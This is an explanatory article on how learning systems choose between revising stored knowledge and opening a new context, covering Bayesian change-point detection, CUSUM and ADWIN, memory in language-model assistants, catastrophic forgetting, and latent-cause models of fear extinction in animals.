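# When AI Systems Should Update Stored Knowledge and When They Should Treat Input as a New Context

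## The choice between revising a memory and starting a new context

A system that keeps learning after its release has to decide whether each new input corrects its stored knowledge, belongs to a different context that needs its own memory, or is noise that should leave no lasting memory. Stored knowledge is whatever the system keeps from earlier inputs. A context is a situation with its own regularities, such as one person's trip to one workplace. The system usually has to infer the context because the input isn't labeled. Statisticians study this problem as change-point detection, neuroscientists as contextual inference, and machine-learning researchers as part of continual learning.

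Suppose that after several weeks of conversation, a personal assistant has stored its user's commute time as about 30 minutes. One morning, a message mentions a 45-minute trip. If roadworks have slowed the usual route, the assistant should revise its record. If the user has taken a second job, or someone else is using the account, both figures are correct and the new one needs a separate context. If an accident on the motorway caused a delay that day, the assistant should leave the record unchanged.

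A wrong choice causes one of two errors. A merging error corrupts existing knowledge by adding input from a different context. If the 45-minute figure came from the user's partner and the assistant averages it with the user's 30 minutes, the result is 37.5 minutes, which is wrong for both people. A splitting error creates a new context for input that should have revised existing knowledge. If the user has moved house and the assistant stores the longer trip as a second commute, it will keep using the 30-minute record and advising the user to leave too late.

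### The decision as odds

Bayes' rule turns the choice between the old context and a new one into a calculation. It starts from the odds of a new context before the figure arrives and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio:

posterior odds of a new context = prior odds × (likelihood of the figure in a new context ÷ likelihood in the old context)

Suppose an assistant expects trip times in the old context to follow a bell curve centred on 30 minutes, with a standard deviation of 3. It has almost no information about a new context, so its prediction there has the same centre but a standard deviation of 15. If the prior probability of a new context is 5%, the prior odds are 1 to 19. For a 36-minute trip, the old curve has a height of 0.0180 and the new one 0.0246. The ratio of new to old is 1.36, so the posterior odds are 1.36 ÷ 19 = 0.072, and the probability of a new context is 0.072 ÷ 1.072,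 or about 7%.

| Reported trip | Likelihood ratio, new to old | Probability of a new context |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.2 | 1% |
| 36 minutes | 1.36 | 7% |
| 39 minutes | 15 | 44% |
| 45 minutes | about 32,600 | over 99.9% |

A trip of exactly 30 minutes is evidence against a new context, because the narrow curve is five times as high there as the wide one. The two explanations fit a trip of a little over 39 minutes equally well. Beyond that point, the probability of a new context rises very fast, because the likelihood ratio grows exponentially with the squared distance from 30.

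The same probability also determines how much of its past a learner should discard. Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise*, analysed a stream of observations whose hidden average occasionally jumps to a new value. Their example is a friend who crosses a river to reach a coffee shop and starts to arrive earlier once a new bridge opens. They proved that the exact Bayesian belief after each observation is a weighted mixture of two beliefs. One combines the observation with everything learned so far, and the other starts again from the prior with the latest observation as its only evidence. The weight on starting again is mS ÷ (1 + mS), where m is the prior odds of a change and S is the likelihood ratio. This weight is the posterior probability in the table. After a 39-minute trip, an ideal learner would therefore put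 44% of its belief on a fresh start and 56% on the old record. The exact mixture takes more memory with every observation, so practical systems approximate it or commit to a single answer.

In that model the old average has no special tendency to return, so a learner loses little by forgetting it. But someone who drives to a second office on Tuesdays is back on the old route on Wednesday, so the assistant has to keep the first record alongside the second. In *Structuring the World*, Tabas, Fiser and colleagues (2026) explain that the brain faces a similar problem, because people rarely have reliable information that the context has changed, and if it has, they must still work out whether the present one is new or familiar. On the theories they review, this inference controls which memories the brain creates, updates and expresses in behaviour. The odds calculation can be extended to several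 known contexts. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes comparing candidate contexts by how well each predicts the observation and how probable it was beforehand, and adding a new context when none of the old ones fits. Latent-cause models add a prior over an unlimited number of contexts. If the assistant already holds a 45-minute record for the second office, it doesn't need to create a new memory for a 45-minute trip on a Tuesday.

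The decision to open a new context should depend on how much more surprising an input is under the old context than under a new one. In information theory, surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to what it then observed. With natural logarithms, and time in minutes, the 45-minute trip has a surprise of about 14.5 under the old context and 4.1 under a new one. The difference, 10.4, is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in the table. High surprise under the old context alone is not enough to justify opening a new one. A report of 300 minutes would be very improbable in both contexts, and a mistyped 30 explains it better than either. Liakoni and colleagues derive the general result, in which the weight on starting again depends on the surprise under the current belief minus the surprise under the prior.

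Near the boundary, the prior matters as much as the evidence. If the prior probability of a new context rises from 5% to 20%, the probability that the 36-minute trip belongs to a new context rises from 7% to 25%, and for the 39-minute trip it rises from 44% to 79%. A designer seldom knows the right prior. To test the effect of a wrong value, Liakoni and colleagues tuned several algorithms for a simulated world with a 0.4% chance of change at each step, then ran them in worlds with other rates. When observations had little noise, every algorithm did much worse once changes came more often than it assumed. The mismatch did less harm to most of the algorithms when observations were very noisy.

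### Outliers and the cost of each error

A 45-minute trip gave a probability of over 99.9% for a new context only because the calculation allowed two explanations. A one-off event, such as an accident, could also explain the trip. If it has the same 5% prior and the same wide curve as the new context, a single reading cannot distinguish between them. Each then gets just under 50%, and ordinary variation on the old route gets about 0.03%.

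The next reading helps a great deal in telling a new context from a one-off. If trips in any one context vary by about 3 minutes around that context's average, and one-offs stay as rare as one in twenty, a second reading of 44 minutes favours a new context over a one-off by roughly 100 to 1. A second reading of 31 minutes favours the one-off by about 60 to 1.

Many standard methods for finding change points, the moments when the process generating the data changes, go wrong on this kind of input. The main example in Fearnhead and Rigaill's *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers* (2016) is a probe lowered down a borehole. Its measurements jump when the rock changes, but it also malfunctions occasionally and records very low values for a short time. A common method divides such a series into segments by minimising the squared errors within each segment plus a fixed penalty for every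 change point. On the raw borehole data, this method could not distinguish the malfunctions from changes in the rock.

Fearnhead and Rigaill proved that if the loss for a single reading can grow without limit, a sufficiently extreme reading always gets its own segment. Capping the loss means that every segment must contain more readings than the penalty divided by the cap. With a cap of 1 and a penalty of 3, a new segment needs at least four readings. This protects the system from isolated outliers, though not from a long enough cluster of them at similar values. It also means that a real change lasting three readings will probably be treated as noise. An assistant built this way would ignore both the motorway accident and a two-day temporary posting.

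How much people learn from a surprising observation depends on whether they expect surprises to reflect lasting changes or one-off accidents. Nassar, Bruckner and Frank (2019), in *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning*, had participants position a shield on a circle to block balls from a hidden cannon. In some blocks, the cannon held its aim for a while and then switched to a random new direction, so a ball far from the shield was a good reason to move. In other blocks, the aim drifted slowly and a stray ball occasionally landed anywhere on the circle, so a distant ball carried almost no information. Surprise increased learning in the first kind of block and decreased it in the second. *Fluctuations in arousal reflect latent state transitions that facilitate behavioural optimization* reports the same contrast after extreme errors,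 and it was stronger in the people who predicted best. However, participants in the cannon study had practised with the cannon in view, while an assistant with a new user has had no such training in whether unusual figures from that user tend to reflect changes or accidents.

The choice depends on how harmful each error would be as well as on the probability of a new context, and the two errors are rarely equally harmful. Leaving one-offs aside, opening a new context has the lower expected harm when its probability exceeds the harm of a splitting error divided by the sum of the two harms. If the harms are equal, the threshold is 50%, and the 39-minute trip goes into the old record. If a merging error would be three times as harmful, the threshold drops to 25% and the same trip gets its own record. Merging would have to be about 14 times as harmful as splitting to justify a new record for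 the 36-minute trip. The difference can be that large when the system keeps only a running average, because nobody can separate two people's commutes once the original figures are gone, while a provisional second record is easy to delete. The assistant can also ask the user, which is sensible at 44% but would soon become irritating at 7%.

### Weights, memory stores and context windows

The harm an error does also depends on where the knowledge is stored. A language-model assistant can hold knowledge in three places: the weights, the numerical parameters set during training; a memory store, which keeps records outside the weights and supplies them when needed; and the context window, the text the model can read at one time.

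Corrections are easiest to make in the context window, because the user only has to state the new figure. However, *When Context Changes* (2026) points out that the earlier and updated statements both stay fully visible to the model, and it treats failures to track the current value as competition between them. The window's contents are also lost to later sessions unless software has saved them, so a user who explains on Monday that the 45 minutes belong to a second job may have to explain it again on Tuesday.

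A memory store keeps records after a session ends. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into formation, evolution and retrieval. The system first extracts information worth keeping, then reconciles it with existing records, and later fetches the records that seem relevant to the task. The choice between revising a record and starting a new context is made mostly during evolution, but retrieval can undo a good choice. *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026) describes a system in which the model's weights stay fixed and the model receives only the records placed in its context window. An assistant with correct commute records for two offices may therefore still give bad advice because it fetched the record for the wrong office.

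Knowledge in a model's weights persists without a retrieval step and reaches every user of that copy of the model. It has no separate slot that an engineer could overwrite, so training on a new fact changes parameters that also support old ones. This can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network abruptly loses earlier learning when it trains on new data. The loss is in effect a merging error inside the weights. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to single digits and then began to teach it to add two. After a single round of the new sums, it could no longer do the old ones properly.

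Large language models have the same weakness, though how severe it is depends on the training. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained an open Qwen3 model on twenty invented facts, one after another. The final model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts when each round of training repeated a bare statement of the fact, and 46% when each round used 24 varied examples. A model that answers wrongly may still retain the knowledge. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on invented biographies, then only on biographies of new people. Its recall of one group of old facts collapsed, partly recovered without further training on those facts, and then began a slower, lasting decline.

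These results reflect the stability-plasticity dilemma, in which a network that changes readily in response to new data tends to lose old knowledge, while one that resists change learns little. The tradeoff depends on the method. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that mixing the original training data back in greatly reduces forgetting. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) confines each update to a small part of a dedicated memory layer. In its tests on single facts, this method learned more of the new facts than training all the weights did, and it forgot much less. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds that the balance between learning and retention still differs from task to task. Keeping separate memories for separate contexts also eases the dilemma, because the new memory can change quickly while the old one stays fixed. This works only if the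 system assigns the input to the right memory.

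## Bayesian change-point detection on a data stream

Assigning input to the right memory is easiest to study on a single stream of readings, where the learner only has to work out whether the process behind them has changed. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) gave an exact method that runs as the data arrive. After each reading, the method computes a probability for every possible position of the last change point and weights its forecasts by those probabilities. Paul Fearnhead and Zhen Liu independently developed the same idea.

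The method treats the stream as a series of segments. Within a segment, the readings are independent draws from one distribution. At a change point, the distribution gets new parameters unrelated to the old ones.

### Run length and hazard rate

The run length is the number of readings since the last change point. With each new reading it either grows by one or drops to zero. The hazard rate is the probability that a run ends at a given length if it has lasted that long. If P(g) is the prior probability that a segment has length g, the hazard is

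H(g) = P(g) ÷ [P(g) + P(g + 1) + P(g + 2) + …]

For a user on a fixed three-month posting, the hazard is near zero until the last week and near one at the end. If a change is equally likely at any moment, the hazard is a constant 1/λ, where λ is the average segment length. Adams and MacKay used a constant hazard in all their experiments.

The algorithm keeps a weight for every possible run length r, with a summary of the readings in that run. For binary data, the summary is a count of ones and a count of zeros. When a reading arrives, each run length has already assigned it a probability, based only on the readings in that run. The algorithm then updates the weights:

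- Growth: new weight of r + 1 = old weight of r × probability that run r gave the reading × (1 − H)
- Reset: new weight of 0 = the sum, over every r, of old weight of r × probability that run r gave the reading × H

The algorithm divides each weight by the total of all the weights to get probabilities. It adds the reading to the summary of each run that grew, and starts the run of length zero from the prior. To forecast the next reading, it averages the predictions from all run lengths, weighting each by the probability of its run length.

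This is a practical form of the ideal mixture that Liakoni and colleagues analysed. Like that mixture, it needs more computation as readings accumulate, because each one adds another possible run length. Adams and MacKay suggest discarding the unlikely lengths once their combined probability falls below a threshold such as 1 in 10,000. The average work per reading then stays constant, at about the expected run length. The recursion needs only a probability for each reading, so a neural network can replace the counts. Other methods apply a simple threshold on surprise to text.

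### Eight ones and then three zeros

Suppose an assistant records a one on each working day when its user takes the usual route and a zero when the user doesn't. The hazard is 1/10, so the assistant expects a change about every ten working days. At the start of a run, it treats every rate of ones between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which is the uniform Beta prior. Under that prior, after *a* ones and *b* zeros, the probability that the next record is a one is (*a* + 1) ÷ (*a* + *b* + 2). Eight ones have just arrived, and to keep the arithmetic short, assume they certainly belong to a single run.

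Then a zero arrives. Its probability is 1/10 under the old run and 1/2 under a new one. With the hazard included, the weights are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the old run and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for a new one. The probability that the zero came from the old run is 0.09 ÷ 0.14, or 64%.

A second zero has probability 2/11 under the old run, 2/3 under a run that began with the first zero, and 1/2 under a run that begins now. The weights of the three runs are therefore 0.643 × 0.9 × 2/11 = 0.105, 0.357 × 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.214, and 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05. The old run's share of the total falls to 28%. After a third zero, its share is 11%, and the run that began with the first zero has 67%.

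| Zeros so far | Probability that the latest zero came from the old run | Forecast of a one next | Forecast if all readings form one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 63% | 82% |
| 2 | 28% | 41% | 75% |
| 3 | 11% | 29% | 69% |

A learner that ignored change points would assign a 69% probability to the usual route on the next day. One that discarded all data from before the first zero would assign 20%. The averaged forecast of 29% lies between them because the evidence for a change at that point is strong but not conclusive.

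Adams and MacKay's algorithm applies the hazard after scoring each reading, so its run-length probabilities differ slightly from these figures. After three zeros, it gives 10% to length 11 (the old run), 60% to length 3, 12% to length 2, 8% to length 1 and 10% to length 0. With a constant hazard H, the probability of length 0 always equals H. The reset step takes the fraction H of every run's weight and the growth step keeps the rest, so the reading cancels out. Length 0 means that a change has just happened and the new run has no readings yet, so the data cannot provide evidence for or against it. A programmer who waits for the probability of length 0 to jump will therefore never see an alarm, because a change shows up as weight on short runs a few readings later.

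The hazard determines how quickly this happens. With a hazard of 1/100, the old run would keep 95%, 82% and 60% of the probability after the same three zeros. The assistant would respond more slowly to a real change of route, but a couple of unusual days would disturb its forecasts less. With the original hazard of 1/10, the old run recovers only from 64% to 75% if the user returns to the usual route the day after the first zero.

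### Results on real data

Adams and MacKay tried the method on three series, including the borehole series that Fearnhead and Rigaill later used, which holds 4,050 magnetic-resonance measurements from the drilling of a well. They modelled the readings as draws from a bell curve whose mean shifts, and expected a change every 250 readings. The run length dropped at points that closely matched the abrupt shifts in the data. Forecasts became less certain immediately after each drop because few readings remained to support them.

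The second series was the daily returns of the Dow Jones share index from July 1972 to June 1975, with the average return fixed at zero and the volatility changing. The plot marks the conviction of two Watergate defendants, the start of the OPEC oil embargo and President Nixon's resignation. The third series was British coal-mining explosions that killed ten or more men between 1851 and 1962, and its plot marks the mining safety law of 1887.

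These experiments are weak evidence of accuracy. Adams and MacKay presented the results as plots, without error rates or a comparison with another method, and a reader can find a notable event near almost any date in 1973 or 1974. The test on the well data was also easier than it looks. In *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch (2023) list this study among those that removed the outliers before running their detectors, and a live system can't clean its data in advance this way.

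### Alarms, delay and the CUSUM test

A forecast can average over possible run lengths without ever settling whether a change has occurred, but a system that writes records to a memory store eventually has to decide. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) traces the study of this decision back to the early twentieth century and Walter Shewhart's control chart for factory measurements. The chart raises an alarm when a single reading falls outside fixed limits. Because it ignores earlier readings, it can take a very long time to detect a small change.

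In 1954, E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence. His cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, compares the known distribution before the change with a specified distribution after it. It keeps a running score W, which starts at zero:

W = the larger of 0 and (previous W + log of the likelihood ratio, new to old)

The test raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold. Resetting negative totals to zero prevents a long quiet period from pushing the total so low that it would hide a later change.

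In the route example, suppose usual-route days make up 90% of days before the change and 50% after it. Each 0 adds log(0.5 ÷ 0.1) = 1.61 to the score, and each 1 subtracts 0.59. Eight 1s leave the score at 0, its minimum. Three 0s then raise it to 1.61, 3.22 and 4.83, so a threshold of 4.6 triggers an alarm on the third 0. If there are 1s among the 0s, the score takes longer to reach the threshold.

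A lower threshold lets the system detect a real change sooner but produces more false alarms. Gary Lorden gave this trade-off its standard form in 1971. As *Beyond boundaries* (2024) explains, he required the average time to a false alarm to exceed a chosen number of readings, then looked for the rule with the smallest worst-case expected delay. He proved that CUSUM approaches the optimum as false alarms become rarer. George Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this criterion if both distributions are known.

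The expected detection delay grows roughly with the logarithm of the average number of readings guaranteed before a false alarm, so making false alarms much rarer adds relatively little delay. A threshold of log γ guarantees an average of at least γ readings before a false alarm, so a threshold of 4.6, the logarithm of 100, guarantees about 100. After a change to a 50% rate, the score rises by 0.51 per reading on average, so the expected delay is roughly 4.6 ÷ 0.51, or nine readings. Raising the threshold to 9.2 increases the guarantee to about 10,000 readings and only doubles the delay, to about eighteen. *Non-Bayesian Quickest Detection with Stochastic Sample Right Constraints* (2013) finds the same logarithmic relation for a detector that is limited in how often it can sample and counts each skipped sample as no evidence.

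The size of the change matters more. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated data from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 whose mean moves from 0 to 0.1. The shift can't be seen in a plot of the data, and a Bayesian detector designed for this problem took about 500 readings to find it. An assistant would face a similar wait to detect that its user's commute had lengthened by one minute, but for most purposes correcting such a small error late does little harm.

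CUSUM's main weakness for a learning system is that it needs to know the new distribution in advance. *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detector achieves Optimal Detection Delay* (2020) removes this requirement with a variant of the Bayesian method that restarts after each detection. Its false-alarm and delay bounds match the best any method can achieve when the distributions before and after the change are both unknown. The designer still has to balance false alarms against delay. *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2023) extends the method to an agent acting in a changing environment, where a single setting has to be small enough to limit false alarms and large enough to limit delay.

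### ADWIN's adjustable window

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, took a different approach that needs neither a hazard rate nor a model of the data. Their method, ADWIN, uses the average of a window of recent readings as its estimate. After each reading, it tries different ways of splitting the window into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it drops readings from the older end. The window therefore grows while the stream is stable and shrinks after a change, so the user doesn't have to guess how quickly the world changes.

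In the basic version, for readings between 0 and 1, the averages must differ by at least

ε = √[ln(4n ÷ δ) ÷ 2m]

Here n is the number of readings in the window, δ is the accepted probability of a false alarm at each step, and m equals 1 ÷ (1/n₀ + 1/n₁), where n₀ and n₁ are the lengths of the two parts. The value of m is small if either part is short, so a few odd readings at the end of a long window can't pass the test. A smaller δ widens the required gap and delays detection.

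With δ at 5%, eight ones followed by three zeros give an ε of about 1.25. Two averages between 0 and 1 can't differ by that much, so ADWIN keeps the whole window and forecasts a one with 73% probability. It would first drop the old readings after the seventh zero. In the Bayesian example, the probability of the old run fell below 50% at the second zero, and the CUSUM test raised its alarm at the third, but both methods started with more information. ADWIN is slower because its guarantee holds for any distribution within the range. Bifet and Gavaldà also give a version that saves time and memory by storing a compressed summary of the window.

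### Returning contexts and gradual drift

All three methods were built to detect changes, and in their basic form they don't store earlier contexts. If the user's roadworks last a month and then end, the Adams-MacKay method treats the return to the usual route as another new run. It starts from the uniform prior, gives a one a probability of 50%, and needs eight more ones before that run's forecast is back to 90%. This splitting error wastes what the system had learned, and it follows from the assumption that the parameters on either side of a change point are unrelated.

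*Bayesian Online Prediction of Change Points* (2019) relaxes that assumption by giving each segment a hidden type, which the algorithm infers together with the run length. Each type has its own prior, so the algorithm starts with better estimates when a new segment is of a familiar type. Each segment still has its own parameters, which the algorithm has to estimate from new readings.

*Flow-Corrected Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Contextual Bandits* (2026) goes further with a method that stores what the system learned in each context. The method is for systems that repeatedly choose an action and see only that action's reward. A CUSUM test monitors the squared errors of the reward forecasts. When it raises an alarm, the method scores how well each stored context explains the recent observations. It reloads the best one if its score meets a cut-off and creates a new context otherwise.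 A cut-off that is too low makes the method more likely to merge a new situation into an old record, while one that is too high makes it more likely to create a duplicate record for a familiar situation.

Gradual drift causes a different problem. Suppose the share of usual-route days falls steadily from 90% to 10% over 200 days. No single day is the change point, so a model with constant segments has to approximate the decline with a series of steps. At each step it discards readings that are only slightly out of date, and between steps its estimate lags behind. *Bayesian Autoregressive Online Change-Point Detection with Time-Varying Parameters* (2024) lets the parameters vary within a segment, so the model need not treat slow drift as a change point. The designer then has to specify how fast the parameters can drift, because a model that follows very fast drift can also treat a genuine jump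 as drift.

### Outliers that imitate changes

In the binary example, a single zero could favour a new run by at most 5 to 1, because the old run still gave zeros a 10% probability. A bell curve sets no such limit, because its tails fall so quickly that one extreme reading can outweigh any amount of earlier evidence and make the standard method report a change.

Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2018), in *Doubly Robust Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Streaming Data with β-Divergences*, measured how often the standard method detects false changes in the well data when the outliers are left in. Their version of the algorithm starts a new run with the latest reading instead of after it, so run length zero can become the most probable. With the standard method, run length zero was the most probable 145 times, and more than 90% of the changes the method declared were false. Choosing the most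 probable division of the whole series into segments worked much better, but the method still mistook eight outliers for changes, and over 40% of its detections were false. Much of the error therefore came from the rule for turning probabilities into alarms.

Knoblauch and colleagues found that replacing the bell curve with a heavier-tailed distribution, such as Student's t, hardly helps. Heavier tails make extreme readings more probable under both the old run and a new one, and the decision depends on the ratio between those two probabilities.

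In standard Bayesian updating, a reading's influence keeps growing with its distance from the forecast. Their own solution uses a different measure of the mismatch between model and data, the β-divergence. Under this measure, the influence rises at first and then falls, so a very distant reading has little effect. They proved that, with suitable settings, no single outlier in a standard regression model can make a change more probable than the run continuing. This gives a Bayesian method the kind of protection that Fearnhead and Rigaill obtained by capping the loss. On the well data, the robust version mistook no outliers for changes, and its squared forecast errors were 10% lower than the standard method's.

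They also analysed nitrogen-oxide levels at 29 measuring stations in London. The robust method found one change, which coincided with the introduction of the congestion charge in February 2003. They report that over 90% of the standard method's detections were false here too, although nobody has an independent list of the real changes in London's air.

The β-divergence method is slow because it requires an approximate optimisation for every run length. Altamirano and colleagues replaced the β-divergence with another robust measure that allows exact updates through simple algebra, and their method ran about ten times faster on the well data. They also tested it on share prices from the day in April 2013 when hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House. The Dow Jones index fell by 150 points within seconds and then recovered. The standard method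 declared three changes that day, while the robust method declared none. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 and prices stayed down, both methods detected the change.

In Altamirano and colleagues' simulated series, with 2% outliers and six real changes, 91% of the robust method's detections were correct, against 60% for the standard method. Both found most of the real changes. The robust method's average delay was longer, at 1.64 against 1.05, but there were only ten series and the standard method's delays varied widely. Altamirano and colleagues conclude that robustness caused no delay, but ten series are too few to establish that. They also used the complete data set to set one of the robust method's parameters. They report that the results were not very sensitive to this parameter, but a live system would have to set it before seeing the data.

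*Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (2021) describes an algorithm that rechecks the last few readings for outliers. For each one, it calculates how probable the whole series would be if that reading were an outlier. If one such explanation is probable enough, the algorithm removes the reading and recalculates the weights of all the run lengths without it. The assistant from the route example could treat one unusual day the same way if it had kept the individual readings.

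## Latent-cause models of animal and human memory

A basic change-point detector discards what it learned before each change, but an animal can reuse an old memory when an old situation returns. One explanation in psychology is that the animal attributes each group of observations to a latent cause, an unobserved source that serves as its guess at the context. Gershman, Monfils and colleagues proposed in *The computational nature of memory modification* (2017) that an animal stores a separate set of expectations for each cause. If a new observation seems to come from a known cause, the animal modifies that cause's memory. If no known cause predicts the observation well, the animal infers a new cause and creates a new memory.

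How a new experience affects memory depends largely on the prediction error, which is the difference between what the animal expected and what happened. In latent-cause models, a moderate error modifies the old memory and a large one creates a new memory.

### The Chinese restaurant process

To compare causes, the learner needs a prior probability for each of them, including one it has never met. The usual choice is the Chinese restaurant process. Its name comes from an imaginary restaurant with unlimited tables, where each new customer tends to join a crowded table but occasionally sits at an empty one. The customers stand for observations and the tables for causes:

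prior of a known cause = N ÷ (n + α)

prior of a new cause = α ÷ (n + α)

Here N is the number of earlier observations from that cause, n is the total number of earlier observations, and α is the concentration, which sets how readily the learner expects new causes. Suppose a learner has attributed 20 observations to one cause and 5 to another, and α is 1. The priors are 20/26 for the first cause, 5/26 for the second and 1/26 for a new one. A new cause can become more probable than the first only if it makes the next observation more than 20 times as probable as the first cause does.

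The commute example used a fixed 5% prior for a new context. Under the Chinese restaurant process, that prior falls with each observation but never reaches zero. With α at 1, it is 1 in 101 after 100 observations, and the process generates an average of about four causes in 25 observations and between seven and eight in 1,000. Designers of artificial networks have borrowed this prior because it favors few causes without limiting their number.

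The plain version doesn't account for when the observations occurred. *Statistical Computations Underlying the Dynamics of Memory Updating* (Gershman, Radulescu and colleagues, 2014) uses a version with a bonus for whichever cause was active last. If the bonus is 4 and the smaller cause was active last, the priors in the example become 20/30, 9/30 and 1/30.

The 2017 model weights each earlier observation by one divided by the time since it occurred, so the more recent cause has an advantage that fades with time. Suppose a learner attributed one observation to cause A and another, two minutes later, to cause B. One minute after the second observation, the weights are 1/3 and 1, so B is three times as probable as A. 100 minutes after the second observation, the weights are 1/102 and 1/100, and the two causes are almost equally probable.

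### Fear that returns after extinction

The main test case is fear extinction. An experimenter repeatedly plays a tone to a rat, followed by a shock, until the rat freezes at the tone. In the extinction phase, the experimenter plays the tone without the shock, and the rat gradually stops freezing. The Rescorla-Wagner model of 1972, a classic account of this kind of learning, represents the strength of the link between tone and shock as a single number. Each tone without a shock lowers that number, so the model predicts that extinction erases the fear.

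The fear often returns after a delay, after a shock without the tone, or when the rat is back in the original training box. Gershman and colleagues explain this with two memories. At first, the prior favours the known cause, so the missing shocks weaken the old memory a little. As the errors persist, a new cause becomes more probable, and the remaining extinction trials go into a second memory in which the tone is harmless, so the fear memory survives. Just after extinction, the second cause is more probable because it is more recent, but after a long delay the two are almost equally probable and some of the fear comes back without any new learning. The model implies that recovery after a delay is never complete, because the older cause can't become more probable than the newer one. Gershman and colleagues accept that their theory doesn't explain a few reports of apparently complete recovery.

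If the shocks have stopped for good, forming a second memory is a splitting error, because the rat keeps its old expectation of shock. If they have stopped only in this box or only for now, a second memory is the right choice. The rat cannot tell which is true from the missing shocks alone.

In the 2017 model, the change in a cause's memory is the product of a learning rate, the probability that the cause is active, and the prediction error. A larger prediction error makes it less likely that the cause is active. Suppose a rat has had 20 pairings of tone and shock, so the prior odds favor the old cause over a new one by 20 to 1, and a new cause starts out predicting no shock. Shocks have a strength of 1, and predictions under either cause follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. The table shows the effect of one tone without a shock.

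| Shock expected under the old cause | Probability of the old cause | Probability × error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94% | 0.19 |
| 0.6 | 73% | 0.44 |
| 1.0 | 7% | 0.07 |

A rat that fully expects a shock learns least about the old cause when the shock doesn't come, because it attributes the missing shock to a new cause. The old memory changes most when the prediction error is moderate, so that the rat has something to learn but still attributes the error to the known cause.

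This suggests that extinction should last longer if the experimenter keeps the errors moderate. In an earlier rat experiment that Gershman and colleagues summarise, one group heard the tone without any shocks, as in ordinary extinction. A second group heard the same number of tones while the shocks became gradually rarer. Both groups showed similarly little fear at the end. Fear later returned in the first group, but the second showed no sign of this. The Rescorla-Wagner model has difficulty explaining this result because it has only one memory to weaken in either group.

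Experiments with drugs provide most of the other evidence. In 2000, Karim Nader and colleagues reported that rats lost an established fear of a tone if they were injected with a drug that blocks protein synthesis shortly after hearing the tone again. Without that reminder, a delayed injection had no effect. In the 2017 model, the drug weakens each cause's memory in proportion to the probability that the cause is active. The model therefore reproduces a finding from fish, mice, rats and crabs that the drug damages the fear memory after one reminder but the extinction memory after several. In the model, the extinction cause has become more probable by then.

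The model also reproduces the finding that older and stronger memories are harder to disrupt. The cause linked to an older memory has less weight in the prior. A stronger memory produces a larger prediction error when the shock is missing, which favours inferring a new cause, although the extra training also raises the old cause's prior.

Gershman and colleagues used one set of parameter values for all these simulations instead of tuning the model to each experiment, but they chose the values by hand and aimed only to reproduce the general pattern of known results. The drug findings fit the theory but are not a severe test of it. In one experiment, animals that received the drug after training lost their fear, but a second dose just before the test restored it. The original model could not explain this, so Gershman and colleagues added the state of being drugged as an extra cue. The effect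 of a memory's age also depends on the version of the theory. In the 2014 model, uncertainty about an unused memory grows with time, so the model allows larger errors for an old memory, which makes the memory easier to modify.

### A reminder before extinction

In 2009 Marie Monfils and colleagues reported that a rat's fear was much less likely to return if the researchers played the tone once, waited between ten minutes and an hour, and then began extinction. Daniela Schiller and colleagues found the same effect in people in 2010, and it was still present a year later. The effect did not occur if the wait before extinction was six hours.

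The result is puzzling because the reminder is a tone without a shock, just like the first trial of ordinary extinction. The main difference is the length of the pause that follows. A common explanation is reconsolidation, in which recalling a memory makes it temporarily unstable and open to rewriting. But as Gershman and colleagues point out, the first trial of ordinary extinction should then make the memory unstable too.

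Their own explanation is that the animal keeps learning from the reminder during the pause. The model alternates between calculating how probable each cause is, given the current memories, and adjusting the memories, given those probabilities. In the table's setup, suppose the rat expects a shock of 0.8 and has a learning rate of 0.3. The old cause starts at a probability of 36%, so the missing shock weakens its memory slightly. This makes the missing shock less surprising under the old cause, whose probability rises to 54% in the second round and 73% in the third. After the third round, the expected shock has fallen to 0.47. When extinction begins, the model assigns most of its trials to the old cause, which weakens the original fear.

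Without a pause, the model has time for only one round and assigns the next tones mainly to a new cause. After a very long pause, the time-weighted prior separates the reminder from the extinction session, so the model again assigns the tones to a new cause. The simulations used pauses of 0, 3 and 100 arbitrary time units, and fear returned after all but the 3-unit pause.

The explanation depends on an assumption about what animals do between trials. Gershman and colleagues limited the model to three rounds because three fit the data best. They propose a more direct test, in which rats perform another task during the pause. If the theory is right, the distraction should prevent the reminder from working.

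The effect is also uncertain. By 2017, several laboratories had replicated it in rodents and people, and several others had failed to. In one failed attempt, researchers waited 29 days between training and the reminder, instead of one day. In another, researchers trained rats in one room and gave them the reminder and extinction in a different box in another room. The model reproduces both failures, because an older memory or an unfamiliar setting makes the original cause less probable. But neither study varied the factor that supposedly caused its failure. The role of age has better support, because a study that directly compared newer and older memories found the newer ones easier to modify. The model doesn't represent other differences between studies, such as the pitch of the tone or the emotional content of pictures used with people.

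A later registered replication of the human experiment, by Anastasia Chalkia and colleagues in 2020, found no lasting reduction in fear. A theory that can explain both successes and failures after the fact gets little support from either. If the effect isn't real, there is no effect for learning during the pause to explain.

### A jump between two sets of lines

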